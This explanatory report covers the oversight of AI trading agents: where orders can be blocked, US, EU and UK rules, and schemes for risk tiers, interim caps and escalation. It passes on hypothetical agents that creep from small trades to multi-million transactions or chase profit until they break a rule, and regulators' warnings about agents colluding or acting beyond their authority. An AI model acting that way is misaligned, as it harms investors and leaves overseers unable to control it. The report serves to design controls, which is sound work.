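# Human review of AI trading agents: risk tiers, position-size limits and escalation

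## What an AI trading agent does and where a firm can intervene

An AI trading agent is software that chooses trades and sends the orders without a person approving each one. Computers have traded on their own for decades, but agents built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are newer. *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), dates the first complete ones to about 2022. Large language models can read the news, write code and revise a plan as they go.

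An AI trading agent can lose money quickly when it makes a mistake, so firms cap what it may hold, cut its exposure when it behaves unusually, and give people the power to stop it. Controls tight enough to stop a broken agent will sometimes stop one that is working properly, because an agent that changes its trading for a good reason can look the same from outside as one that has broken.

### Four basic terms

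A position is the amount of one asset that an account holds or has sold short. (To sell short is to borrow an asset and sell it, in the hope of buying it back for less.)

Gross exposure is the combined value of all long and short positions, without subtracting the shorts from the longs. An account with $3m in one company's shares and a $2m short position in another's has a gross exposure of $5m and a net exposure of $1m. Firms watch gross exposure because long and short positions don't always offset each other, and both can lose money on the same day.

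Volatility is the standard deviation of an asset's returns over a stated period. If a share has a daily volatility of 2%, a $1m position in it commonly gains or loses about $20,000 in a day. A position of the same size therefore carries more risk in a more volatile share.

Drawdown is the fall in an account's value, or in a price, from its latest peak. An account that rose to $10m and has since fallen to $9.2m has a drawdown of 8%. A drawdown limit takes effect only after the account has lost money, whereas an exposure limit takes effect before.

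### The path of an order

Suppose an agent decides to buy $200,000 of shares in a carmaker. Xia and colleagues describe the loop that leads to such a decision. The agent takes in prices and text, retrieves records of earlier trades from its memory, reasons its way to a candidate trade and passes it to an execution module, which turns it into an order. The outcome then feeds into the next round. From the decision onward, someone can block the order at each of these points:

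1. The trading tool. A language model produces only text. To trade, it has to call a tool, a piece of ordinary software that accepts instructions in a set format (buy, this share, this many, at no more than this price). A firm that withholds the tool, or supplies a read-only version, leaves the agent free to plan and unable to buy.

2. A gate behind the tool. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, describe two research systems with such gates. AgenticAITA prescribes the form in which each stage must hand on its output, and a fixed check with no language model in it blocks any action that breaks the safety rules. SAE applies exposure budgets, waiting periods, restrictions on trading venues and limits on slippage, the gap between the price expected and the price obtained. Hua and colleagues also name the drawback, which is that a strict gate may reject a useful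 action because it does not fit the rules.

3. Human approval, where the firm requires it. The order waits until a person says yes. Software that needs this for every order only proposes trades, and becomes a trading agent when someone switches the approvals off.

4. The firm's risk check. Separate software works out what the account would hold if the order went through and compares the result with the hard limits, which the agent cannot override. If only $150,000 of room remains under the gross limit, the $200,000 order stops here, however good the agent's argument for it.

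5. The broker. It checks that the account can pay and that the order's size and price are plausible, and it can refuse the order.

6. The exchange. Its systems reject malformed orders and prices far from the current market, and it can suspend trading in a share altogether.

7. The wait for a counterparty. An order that the exchange has accepted may not execute at once, and until it does the firm can try to cancel it. A kill switch cancels all of an agent's unexecuted orders and stops new ones.

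Once a buy order executes, the firm can no longer block it. The firm owns the shares and can only sell them at whatever price the market then offers.

The people and systems further along this path have less information. An order for $200,000 is unremarkable to a broker that handles thousands like it. The firm's records show that this agent normally buys $80,000 at a time, so the firm is better placed to compare the order with the agent's habits. Even the firm may see only part of what the agent is doing. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a proposed framework for controlling AI agents while they run, point out that some agent software lets a monitor follow plans and changes of goal, while other software exposes mainly the finished actions. They also show why checking actions one at a time can fail. For example, an agent might do market research, consult a client, assess the risk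 and execute the trade. Each step looks compliant, but the agent has broken a rule that someone independent must approve the trade between analysis and execution.

### Fixed algorithms and agents that change their own plans

A fixed trading algorithm follows rules that a programmer wrote. It might buy a share whenever the price falls 5% below its 20-day average, put 1% of the account into each purchase and sell after ten days. Such a program can lose money, and a bug can make it lose money very fast. But the same data and settings produce the same orders, and the rules change only when somebody releases new code. Many conventional systems also contain a machine-learning model whose workings are opaque. Xia and colleagues say these models predict prices or returns without an explicit chain of reasoning or much capacity to adapt.

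A language-model agent produces its own plan, which can change from one day to the next. Hua and colleagues reserve the word "agentic" for systems that typically break a goal into subtasks, use outside tools, keep track of their state and update their behaviour through feedback or repeated planning. The extent of this updating varies. FinMem, one of the systems they review, stores past trading outcomes and adjusts its risk tolerance as market conditions change. ATLAS rewrites the central agent's prompt, its standing instructions, in response to market results. Xia and colleagues describe a more radical change, called structural self-evolution, in which the agent alters its strategy code or the procedure by which it updates itself.

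All of this can happen without a new software release, which weakens the usual safeguard of testing before launch. Test results for an agent describe it only as it was when tested, whereas those for a fixed algorithm stay informative until the next release, unless markets change. Wang and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases, neither of which requires a dramatic malfunction. In one, an agent cleared for small retail trades works its way up to multi-million-dollar transactions without exceeding its original permissions. In the other, an agent pursues profit by increasingly aggressive means until it has borrowed too much or broken a rule.

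The ability to change is also much of the reason for using an agent. Hua and colleagues note that profitable signals often weaken as markets change, and an agent barred from adapting would keep trading on stale ones. The agent will give a fluent reason for a change, but a firm can't rely on that alone. Xia and colleagues warn that such explanations need structured decision logs and observations tied to real data if they are to match what the system did.

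### Who uses trading agents now

The most visible use is among private investors. In May 2026, the American brokerage Robinhood opened its platform to agents that customers bring themselves. Each agent gets a separate account and can use only the money the customer deposits there. The customer receives a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Robinhood's launch disclosures state that it does not supervise or monitor these agents and that AI-driven strategies may be difficult to stop in real time (Robinhood, 2026).

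On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app for people with no technical skill, and said that more than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts with an earlier, more technical version. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would have access from that week, but Robinhood said only that the agents were "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". The 29 million figure is therefore the size of the potential audience, and neither figure shows how many people let an agent trade unattended. A third reported figure, nearly 30 million a day, counts the times agents use Robinhood's tools and should not be read as a count of trades.

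Roberts reports that customers of the built-in agents can limit how much the agent trades at a time. Approval of each trade is on by default, but the customer can turn it off. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) points out that the customer still bears any loss in that case. A private investor has no risk department, so these settings replace all the controls a firm would have on its side of the order path. None of them tightens automatically when the agent starts to trade differently. Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase as other companies that let customers connect their own agents.

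Institutions have moved more slowly on trading itself. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reported that major US banks were giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management by July, but a job on a trading desk doesn't necessarily include the authority to send orders. The investment manager Man Group confirmed in mid-2025 that it had deployed AlphaGPT. According to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, AlphaGPT generates trading ideas, codes them and tests them on past data. These steps all happen before there is an order to block. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in November that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production.

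The same month, human traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. Their forecast deserves some skepticism because their own jobs are at stake, but it is consistent with the research literature. Hua and colleagues found that current systems concentrate on discovering signals and seldom connect this to portfolio construction, execution and risk control. Most of the evidence on execution comes from past data or dry runs, with little testing against live trading costs. A firm setting up controls now therefore has few published records of live agents to learn from.

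### The control sequence

The controls form a sequence. A firm first assigns the agent to a risk tier, which determines how much the agent may do alone and how closely people watch it. The firm then sets hard limits for that tier and records the agent's normal behaviour as a baseline. A deviation is any measured departure from the baseline, whether a fault or a sound decision caused it. When a deviation persists, an interim cap, tighter than the ordinary limit, applies automatically until a person has reviewed the case. The reviewer can lift the cap, keep it or restrict the agent further. If the deviation continues, the case escalates to someone with more authority, usually with a stricter limit on the agent. The MI9 paper, by Wang and colleagues, states this idea compactly. They worked in model risk management at Barclays but wrote in their own names. In their example, a trading agent's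 position sizes keep deviating while its stated goal stays the same, and the system responds with an alert, closer monitoring and limits on position size pending human review.

Wang and colleagues argue against switching off a trading agent by reflex at the first sign of trouble, because stopping it halfway through its work may leave positions unhedged. If an agent has bought one stock and is stopped before it sells another short as protection, the firm is left with only the purchase. An interim cap, if designed to do so, can limit further growth in positions while letting the agent finish or unwind the trades it began.

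### A running example

In this invented example, a firm runs an agent with a gross exposure limit of $20m. The agent normally holds ten positions averaging $1.0m, with a standard deviation of $0.2m across positions, so its gross exposure is about $10m, half the limit. Over two weeks the average position rises to $1.5m while the number of positions stays at ten, which raises gross exposure to about $15m.

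The hard limit has not blocked any orders, because positions could grow to an average of $2.0m before it did. Each purchase was an ordinary one that a broker and an exchange would accept. But the firm now has 50% more at stake. If it owns all ten shares outright and they all fall by 10% together, it loses $1.5m instead of the $1.0m it would have lost two weeks earlier.

There may be a good reason for the change. Suppose the daily volatility of these shares has dropped from 2% to about 1.3%. A $1.5m position now swings by roughly $20,000 on a typical day, as a $1.0m position did before, so an agent that aims for steady risk should have bought more. But the cause could also be a faulty data feed that overstates the value of the account by 50%. An agent that puts a fixed share of the account into each position would then buy 50% more than it should, and its orders could look exactly the same.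 The agent remains $5m below its limit, and nobody at the firm yet knows whether the change is a fault.

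## Which controls the rules already require

The firm in the example has legal duties whether a person, a fixed algorithm or a language model chooses its trades. In the United States, the main duty falls on the broker that provides the connection to the exchange. In the EU and the UK, the trading firm itself has detailed duties. These rules are fairly strict about single orders and total exposure, but they are much less useful for dealing with an agent whose trading behavior changes while it stays inside its limits.

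### The US market access rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches buyers with sellers), including brokers that give customers the use of that access. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), such a broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to limit its own financial exposure. They have to stop two kinds of order before it reaches the market:

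- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- orders that look like mistakes, because the price or size is outside set bounds or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker can test size one order at a time or over a short period.

SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the controls cover every order, whether a trader typed it or a computer generated it. If any electronic system takes part in the execution, the broker must automate the checks too. A person who approves an AI agent's orders one by one is therefore no substitute for them. (The answers are the staff's views and don't bind anyone as the rule does.)

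Neither the rule nor the staff specifies a dollar threshold. The broker uses its own judgment to set one, but the SEC expects it to look into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, record why it chose the threshold, and keep checking that the threshold still fits. A customer that hands its trading to an agent has arguably changed its trading pattern, which would be a reason to review the threshold.

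The threshold applies to each customer's total. Suppose a broker sets it at $25m, measured as gross exposure, for a firm running three agents that hold $8m each. An order for $1.5m from any of them would bring the total to $25.5m, so the broker must reject it. But if two of the agents sold everything, the third could build a $25m position without a rejection. The rule allows for finer thresholds "where appropriate", such as by sector or by security, but it does not require a cap for each agent.

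The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". SEC staff read this to mean that only the broker, and not even an affiliated company, may adjust a customer's limit during the day. So neither the customer nor the customer's agent can raise the broker's limit. The protection is weaker when the agent belongs to the broker, because the rule gives control to the broker as a firm and doesn't address whether the broker's own trading software may change the settings.

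Surveillance staff must receive reports of executed trades immediately. At least once a year the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The SEC's first penalty under the rule, in 2013, followed the runaway orders at the brokerage Knight Capital.

The rule doesn't cover futures or options on futures, so if an agent trades both shares and futures, these checks cover only part of its exposure. The rule applies to the broker with exchange access, which may not be the company whose app the customer sees. If a firm splits an agent's trading between two brokers, each broker applies its own threshold and neither sees the total.

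The rule mainly protects the broker and the market. A private investor who gives an agent $5,000 to trade can lose most of it without coming near any threshold that concerns the broker. The broker's checks would probably also have allowed the rise in exposure in the running example.

### FINRA's supervision rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the industry body that oversees US brokers. Its Rule 3110 requires a firm to review securities transactions for signs of insider trading, manipulation and other violations, and to investigate suspicious trades promptly. The duty covers trades for the firm's own account, including those made by an agent the firm runs. However, it concerns possible breaches of the law. If a faulty data feed makes an agent buy 50% too much, the error is costly but usually lawful, and the larger positions alone would not trigger this duty to investigate.

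FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists weaknesses in firms' surveillance for manipulation, and monitoring an agent can fail in the same ways. Some firms set alert thresholds too low or too high to pick out meaningful activity, or never revisited them as the business changed. Some looked at too short a period and missed patterns that build up over several days. Others reviewed alerts late, kept no record of their conclusions, or had no process for escalating the manipulation they detected. A daily check misses patterns like the two-week rise in position size in the example.

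FINRA has so far offered firms topics to consider about AI agents. The December 2025 report suggests that firms think about where to put a person in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and what guardrails should restrict the agent's behavior. Greg Ruppert, a FINRA executive, repeated the report's list of risks in a later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. Agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give, and their multi-step reasoning can be hard to audit. A badly designed reward can also lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors, the firm or the market.

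Ruppert lists "trade execution agents," which trade under varying degrees of human oversight, among the types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore. The post creates no new requirements. FINRA holds that its rules are technology-neutral and already apply, which leaves each firm to work out what reasonable supervision of an agent looks like.

### RTS 6 in the EU and the UK

European law is more specific. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, known as RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that use algorithmic trading, meaning trading in which a computer decides such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. A language-model agent that picks its own trades fits that description. The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU. These articles, as the EU adopted them, bear most directly on an agent:

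- **Articles 5 to 8, testing and launch.** The firm tests an algorithm away from the live market, checks that it works with the exchange's systems, and obtains approval from a person whom senior management has designated. Before launch it sets limits on the number of instruments, on the price, value and number of orders, on the strategy's positions and on the number of trading venues.
- **Article 9, annual self-assessment.** Every year the firm reviews its algorithms, its governance and its controls. The risk function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it where the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it.
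- **Article 11, material changes.** A designated person reviews any material change to the live trading systems before it takes effect.
- **Article 12, kill functionality.** The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once, on every venue. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.
- **Article 15, pre-trade controls.** The firm sets price bounds, maximum order values and volumes, and a ceiling on the number of messages it sends to a venue. It also needs a throttle that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on.
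- **Article 16, real-time monitoring.** The trader in charge watches the algorithm's orders live, and so does a separate risk function. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and staff must act on them as soon as possible.
- **Article 17, post-trade controls.** The firm tracks its actual exposure continuously. If one of these controls triggers, the firm has to respond, which may mean adjusting the algorithm or shutting it down.

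Of these rules, Article 15's throttle comes closest to an automatic restriction pending human review. Because it counts repetitions, it would catch an agent stuck in a loop, buying the same share every few seconds, but would miss one that makes its usual number of purchases at one and a half times the usual size.

Article 11 fits language-model agents awkwardly because it is written for changes that one person proposes and another reviews before they go live. ATLAS, one of the research systems described earlier, rewrites its central agent's prompt in response to market results. If a firm treats every rewrite as a material change, a person must approve each one in advance, and the agent loses much of its ability to adapt. Treating none of them as material would let the agent's trading change a great deal with no review under this article. Classifying changes by their effect on positions, rather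 than by whether code has changed, might be a workable compromise, though the regulation doesn't prescribe it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, also supervises the financial soundness of UK banks and the largest investment firms. Its supervisory statement SS5/18, issued in June 2018, sets out its expectations for governance, the approval of algorithms, testing, inventories and risk controls. The statement also covers trading in otherwise unregulated instruments, such as spot foreign exchange. A supervisory statement isn't a rule, but the PRA is likely to question a bank that ignores one.

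### What the UK regulator found at ten firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, has checked how well firms meet RTS 6. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025), it examined ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report with the supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to discuss particular points.

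The firms did best on pre-trade controls, which were adequate at all ten. Many ran these controls on an internal server so that any order that breached them could not leave the firm. Firms introduced new algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely, and many repeated the full review of long-established algorithms before using them in a new market. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a new review whenever it gains access to a new asset class, even if it has a good record in others.

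Most firms also kept complete inventories of their algorithms. The better inventories recorded what each algorithm was meant to do, who owned it, who could operate it and on which markets, and some included its risk parameters. A written description of intended behaviour helps a reviewer judge later whether an agent's new behaviour is a fault.

The FCA found more problems with documentation and expertise. Some firms had outdated policies or had never written down what counts as a material change. At some, it was unclear who was responsible for the pre-trade and post-trade controls. Some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders, although RTS 6 requires them to have at least a general understanding. Simulation tests at some firms covered too few market scenarios. A few self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing.

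Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some had a poor technical understanding of how those algorithms were developed. This finding probably matters most for AI agents, because a firm that builds an agent on a commercial language model is in much the same position. It didn't train the model and can't inspect how the developer did. It can still test the finished agent in its own simulated market, and would be unwise to treat the developer's general safety tests as a replacement.

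Some firms did more than the rules require. They had a senior manager approve every change, material or not, or searched for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. The second practice would work well for agents, because an agent can change its behaviour without anyone filing a change request.

Where it saw fit, the FCA required an attestation, a formal statement in which a firm commits to fixing a problem. In its response to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA confirmed that it had used attestations with two firms and had made no further data requests since finishing the review. Two out of ten is a notable share for rules that had been in force for more than seven years, but the sample is too small to give a rate for the industry. The review measured compliance and did not examine whether firms with better controls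 lost less money, so it can't show whether the controls are worth their cost.

### What regulators are still debating

The Bank of England has become more concerned about agents over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The two statements are compatible because the later one concerns what agents could do if their use spreads.

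Two weeks after that warning, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, individually and in groups. The Bank still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. Risk tiers are based on the same idea, but the Bank hasn't specified what the tiers should be.

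Business Quarter also reports a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still made, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The shares total 150%, so many firms evidently use more than one kind. They cover financial services as a whole and don't show how many of these agents trade. The more alarming claim that 72% of US banks lack AI kill switches or protocols for reporting failures deserves little weight until its sample and questions can be checked.

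Agents could cause trouble together even when each works as its owner intended, which is a harder problem for regulators. If many of them read the same news and reach the same conclusion, they may all sell at once. The checks required under Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 cover one firm at a time and would not reveal this in advance. Firms' own safeguards could even add to the selling if a sharp market move triggered many of them to cut exposure in the same hour. The Bank is studying such effects with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, through Project Logos, which puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets.

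There is less agreement about what firms should have to do. In a May 2024 speech quoted in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall argued in a personal capacity that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and outside human oversight, including a kill switch, and that managers are responsible for the harm done by algorithms they deploy. In September 2026 the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Investment firms subject to RTS 6 must already have one for their trading algorithms, so his demand adds little for them. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, doubts that a person can realistically stay in the loop for every action an agent takes, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

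According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee considers it unsettled who is accountable and who pays compensation when an automated transaction goes wrong. Firms will also need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority. Article 12 of RTS 6 already requires something similar inside a trading firm, but it doesn't help a broker that receives orders from a customer's own agent. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption that cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management.

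The table compares the binding duties with the guidance and with the matters these rules leave to the firm. In the table, "RTS 6" covers both the EU and the UK.

| Control | Mandatory | Guidance or good practice | Not covered by these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before an order | Rule 15c3-5 for US brokers with market access; RTS 6, Article 15 | SEC staff answers on choosing thresholds | The dollar amounts |
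| Position cap for each agent | RTS 6, Article 8: position limits for each strategy before launch | FCA: list each algorithm's risk parameters in the inventory | In the US, any cap below the customer's total |
| Testing and approval of changes | RTS 6, Articles 5 to 8 and 11 | PRA statement SS5/18; FCA: look for changes that staff misclassified | Whether an agent's change to its own plan is "material" |
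| Live monitoring | RTS 6, Article 16; in the US, immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | FINRA: consider how to track an agent's actions | A baseline of the agent's normal behaviour |
| Kill switch | RTS 6, Article 12 | Hall's 2024 speech | In the US, Rule 15c3-5 does not name one |
| Automatic restriction until a person reviews | RTS 6, Article 15, for repeated executions only | None specific | An interim cap triggered by a deviation |
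| Review of unusual trading | FINRA Rule 3110: prompt investigation of possible violations | FINRA: review alerts on time and record the findings | A deadline for reviewing a lawful deviation |
| Escalation | RTS 6, Article 16: act on alerts as soon as possible | FINRA: set out escalation steps for manipulation | Who takes over when a deviation persists, and when |
| Risk tiers | None | Bank of England: safeguards should grow with an agent's authority | The number of tiers and the criteria for each |

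## Assigning an agent to a risk tier

Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 sorts trading agents by risk, so a firm has to design its own tiers. US banks can't take them from the federal guidance on model risk either, because the version regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, 2026). Singapore's central bank comes closer with guidelines, issued in October 2026 and effective from October 2027, that call for financial firms to manage AI in proportion to its risk (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), the draft criteria for judging an AI system are the consequences of its failure or misuse, its complexity and the degree of human involvement, but a firm still has to turn these criteria into tiers.

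### The Agency-Risk Index

One method is the Agency-Risk Index, part of the MI9 framework by Wang and colleagues. It rates an agent on three dimensions. Autonomy is the agent's ability to carry out multi-step tasks on its own, adaptability is its ability to change its behaviour in response to feedback, and continuity is how much it carries over from one session to the next. Each dimension has four criteria, and a reviewer scores each one from 0 to 3 in whole numbers. The table shows both ends of each scale, with invented scores for the agent in the running example.

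| Criterion | 0 points | 3 points | Example agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: multi-step planning | Single actions only | Replans as it goes and sets sub-goals | 2: makes long plans with branches |
| Autonomy: goal management | Fixed goals | Creates and redefines its own goals | 1: adjusts settings within a fixed goal |
| Autonomy: resource orchestration | One tool per task | Finds new resources and delegates to subagents | 2: coordinates several tools at once |
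| Autonomy: decision authority | A person approves every action | Decides everything and reports afterwards | 2: acts within set bounds and escalates exceptions |
| Adaptability: strategy evolution | One fixed strategy | Invents strategies by experiment | 2: switches between predefined strategies |
| Adaptability: performance learning | Learns nothing from results | Carries lessons from one field to another | 2: improves from its own gains and losses |
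| Adaptability: environmental responsiveness | Works in one predefined setting | Adapts to novel settings | 2: adjusts as market conditions change |
| Adaptability: interaction adaptation | Same manner with everyone | Adapts its personality and style | 0: sends orders in one fixed format |
| Continuity: memory architecture | Remembers nothing | Consolidates some memories and discards others | 2: keeps and updates selected records |
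| Continuity: operational continuity | Starts afresh each time | Persists over long periods | 3: trades for months without a reset |
| Continuity: state complexity | Tracks no internal state | Prepares for states it predicts | 2: tracks ten positions at once |
| Continuity: knowledge integration | Accumulates nothing | Forms general concepts from experience | 1: retains standard procedures |

The agent scores 7 for autonomy, 6 for adaptability and 8 for continuity. Each dimension has a maximum of 12, so the formula divides each total by 12 and averages the results:

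index = (7/12 + 6/12 + 8/12) ÷ 3 = 21/36 = 0.58

The result is always between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues divide that range into four tiers, and agents in higher tiers get more of MI9's controls and more frequent monitoring.

| Tier | Name | Index | Points out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic agency | Up to 0.25 | 0 to 9 |
| 2 | Semi-agentic | Above 0.25, up to 0.50 | 10 to 18 |
| 3 | Highly capable | Above 0.50, up to 0.75 | 19 to 27 |
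| 4 | Fully agentic | Above 0.75 | 28 to 36 |

The example agent falls in the third tier, well away from the fourth. An agent with 27 points (0.75) is also in the third tier, but one more point would move it into the fourth (0.78). It could gain that point if its owner gave it a tool for creating subagents, which would raise resource orchestration from 2 to 3 and would be a sensible reason to watch it more closely. It could also gain the point under interaction adaptation if its chat window adjusted its tone to each user, though this would not affect its trades.

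Careful reviewers could easily differ by a point on several criteria. Even the examples in the MI9 paper are imprecise. It gives a customer support agent an index of 0.71, which whole-number scores can't produce (25 points give 0.69 and 26 give 0.72). A firm can reduce the effect of these differences by having two people score each agent separately and putting borderline cases in the stricter tier. At least one scorer should come from outside the team that runs the agent, since that team will usually prefer the lower tier.

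### Whether equal weights make sense

Wang and colleagues weight the dimensions equally because each needs a different kind of control. Autonomy requires authorisation checks, adaptability requires monitoring of behaviour, and continuity requires oversight of what the agent stores. This is a good argument for keeping three separate scores but a weaker one for adding them together, because a firm can't tell from the total which control the agent needs.

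The total can also rank agents in the wrong order. An agent with 12 points for autonomy and 3 for each of the other dimensions has an index of exactly 0.50. It is placed in the second tier, although it sets its own goals and is accountable to people only after it acts. An agent with 3 points for autonomy, 7 for adaptability and 9 for continuity is placed in the third tier, even if a person approves every one of its orders. Wang and colleagues give no loss data to justify the weights.

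*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) argues that low scores elsewhere should never offset some risks in finance, such as access to payments and the right to take irreversible actions. It proposes keeping a profile with many dimensions and treating such risks as hard gates.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) apply a similar principle in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. They score twelve dimensions from 1 to 3, and a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3, so an unattended trading agent belongs in the top tier whatever its other scores. The drawback is that the top tier fills up, which does little to help a firm set priorities for oversight. Four of the seven agent types that Liu and colleagues score as illustrations fall in that tier.

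The method also relies on judgment, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective. They give algorithmic trading agents as an example of "transaction agents," but their sample profile for that type has the lowest score for authority to act, which they reserve for read-only or advisory systems. The type therefore comes out as medium risk.

### The money an agent controls

The largest gap in the Agency-Risk Index for trading is that none of its twelve criteria concerns money. A sophisticated agent with $10,000 to trade might score 30 points and be placed in the fourth tier, while a simple program with $100m might score 9 and be placed in the first. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that the power to carry out transactions, rather than autonomy, makes an agent a financial one. On that view, a simple script that can move assets may qualify, while a highly autonomous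 customer-service bot that can't create obligations does not.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, offer a way to account for money when assigning a tier. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the loan they would lose and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee replace these with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius," or reach.

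Suppose, with invented figures, that the sophisticated agent has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a year and the simple program a 0.5% chance, and that a fault would lose half the money each controls. The simple program's expected annual loss is $250,000, a thousand times the sophisticated agent's $250, even though the program is a tenth as likely to have a serious fault.

MI9 does consider money later, when the firm decides how strongly to restrict an agent that has misbehaved. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring five context factors from 1 to 3: business impact, financial exposure, regulatory scope, difficulty of recovery and time sensitivity. Their formula picks the level of restriction that is most probable given the tier, these factors and the firm's policy, but it doesn't specify how to weight the factors.

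Wang and colleagues' top band for financial exposure starts at a potential loss of $100,000. The example agent normally holds about $10m, so if it owns its shares outright, a fall of little more than 1% in its holdings would put it in that band. Most institutional trading agents would probably be in the top band too, and this factor could not distinguish a $1m account from a $100m one. The paper presents the bands as an example, so a firm can set its own.

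Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, include potential harm from the start. They multiply an impact score from 1 to 10 by an autonomy score from 1 to 5, then blend the product with a score for the agent's tools, capped at 20:

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Their example of a trade-execution agent scores 10 for impact, 5 for autonomy and 13 for tools. Their formula converts these to 35.2 out of a possible 38, well above the 28.5 needed for the strictest tier. However, an agent with direct access to a trading or credit system and no human confirmation scores 10 for impact whether it has $10,000 or $100m, so a firm that uses this formula should add its own dollar bands.

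The formula also gives a lot of weight to human approval. If a person must approve each of the trade-execution agent's actions, its autonomy score drops from 5 to 1. Even if its impact score stays at 10, the total falls to 11.2 and the agent moves from the strictest tier to the most lenient.

### Authority and approval

A firm can decide what an agent may do without human approval more easily than it can change how capable the language model is. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) divides trading authority into four levels: retrieving market data, proposing trades, submitting orders that someone has approved, and executing and adapting alone. The same model could work at any of these levels and would need different governance at each.

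ARIA, the architecture that de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues proposed in September 2026, has five levels, each with its own form of human oversight.

| ARIA level | Who approves or checks |
|---|---|
| L0, supervised | A person reviews every output before anything happens |
| L1, assisted | The agent proposes and gives its reasoning; a person approves within a set time |
| L2, monitored | The agent acts alone within tight bounds, under live monitoring, and contact with a bound triggers escalation |
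| L3, delegated | The agent acts alone within broad bounds; people audit it periodically |
| L4, autonomous | People check afterwards and look at exceptions |

A higher ARIA level gives an agent more freedom, whereas a higher MI9 tier means closer control. A cautious firm might therefore start a very capable agent at ARIA's L0 even though it is in MI9's fourth tier. Software at L0 or L1 only proposes trades, so it becomes a trading agent at L2. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues reserve L4 for well-understood work with little potential for catastrophe, which would exclude most agents trading large sums.

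They call the five levels a simplification of an authority profile that also records, among other things, how much is at stake, whether actions are reversible and how quickly a person can respond.

Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by how reviewers respond to its proposals, as recorded in its logs, because an approval requirement is useful only if reviewers consider what they approve. If reviewers take time over proposals and sometimes edit or reject them, the agent counts as one that needs approval. If they accept everything by reflex, it goes in the next tier up, among agents that handle whole tasks alone, whatever the software settings require. This closes a loophole in Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, where an approval button that nobody uses seriously could move an agent from the strictest tier to the most lenient.

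### Combining capability with exposure

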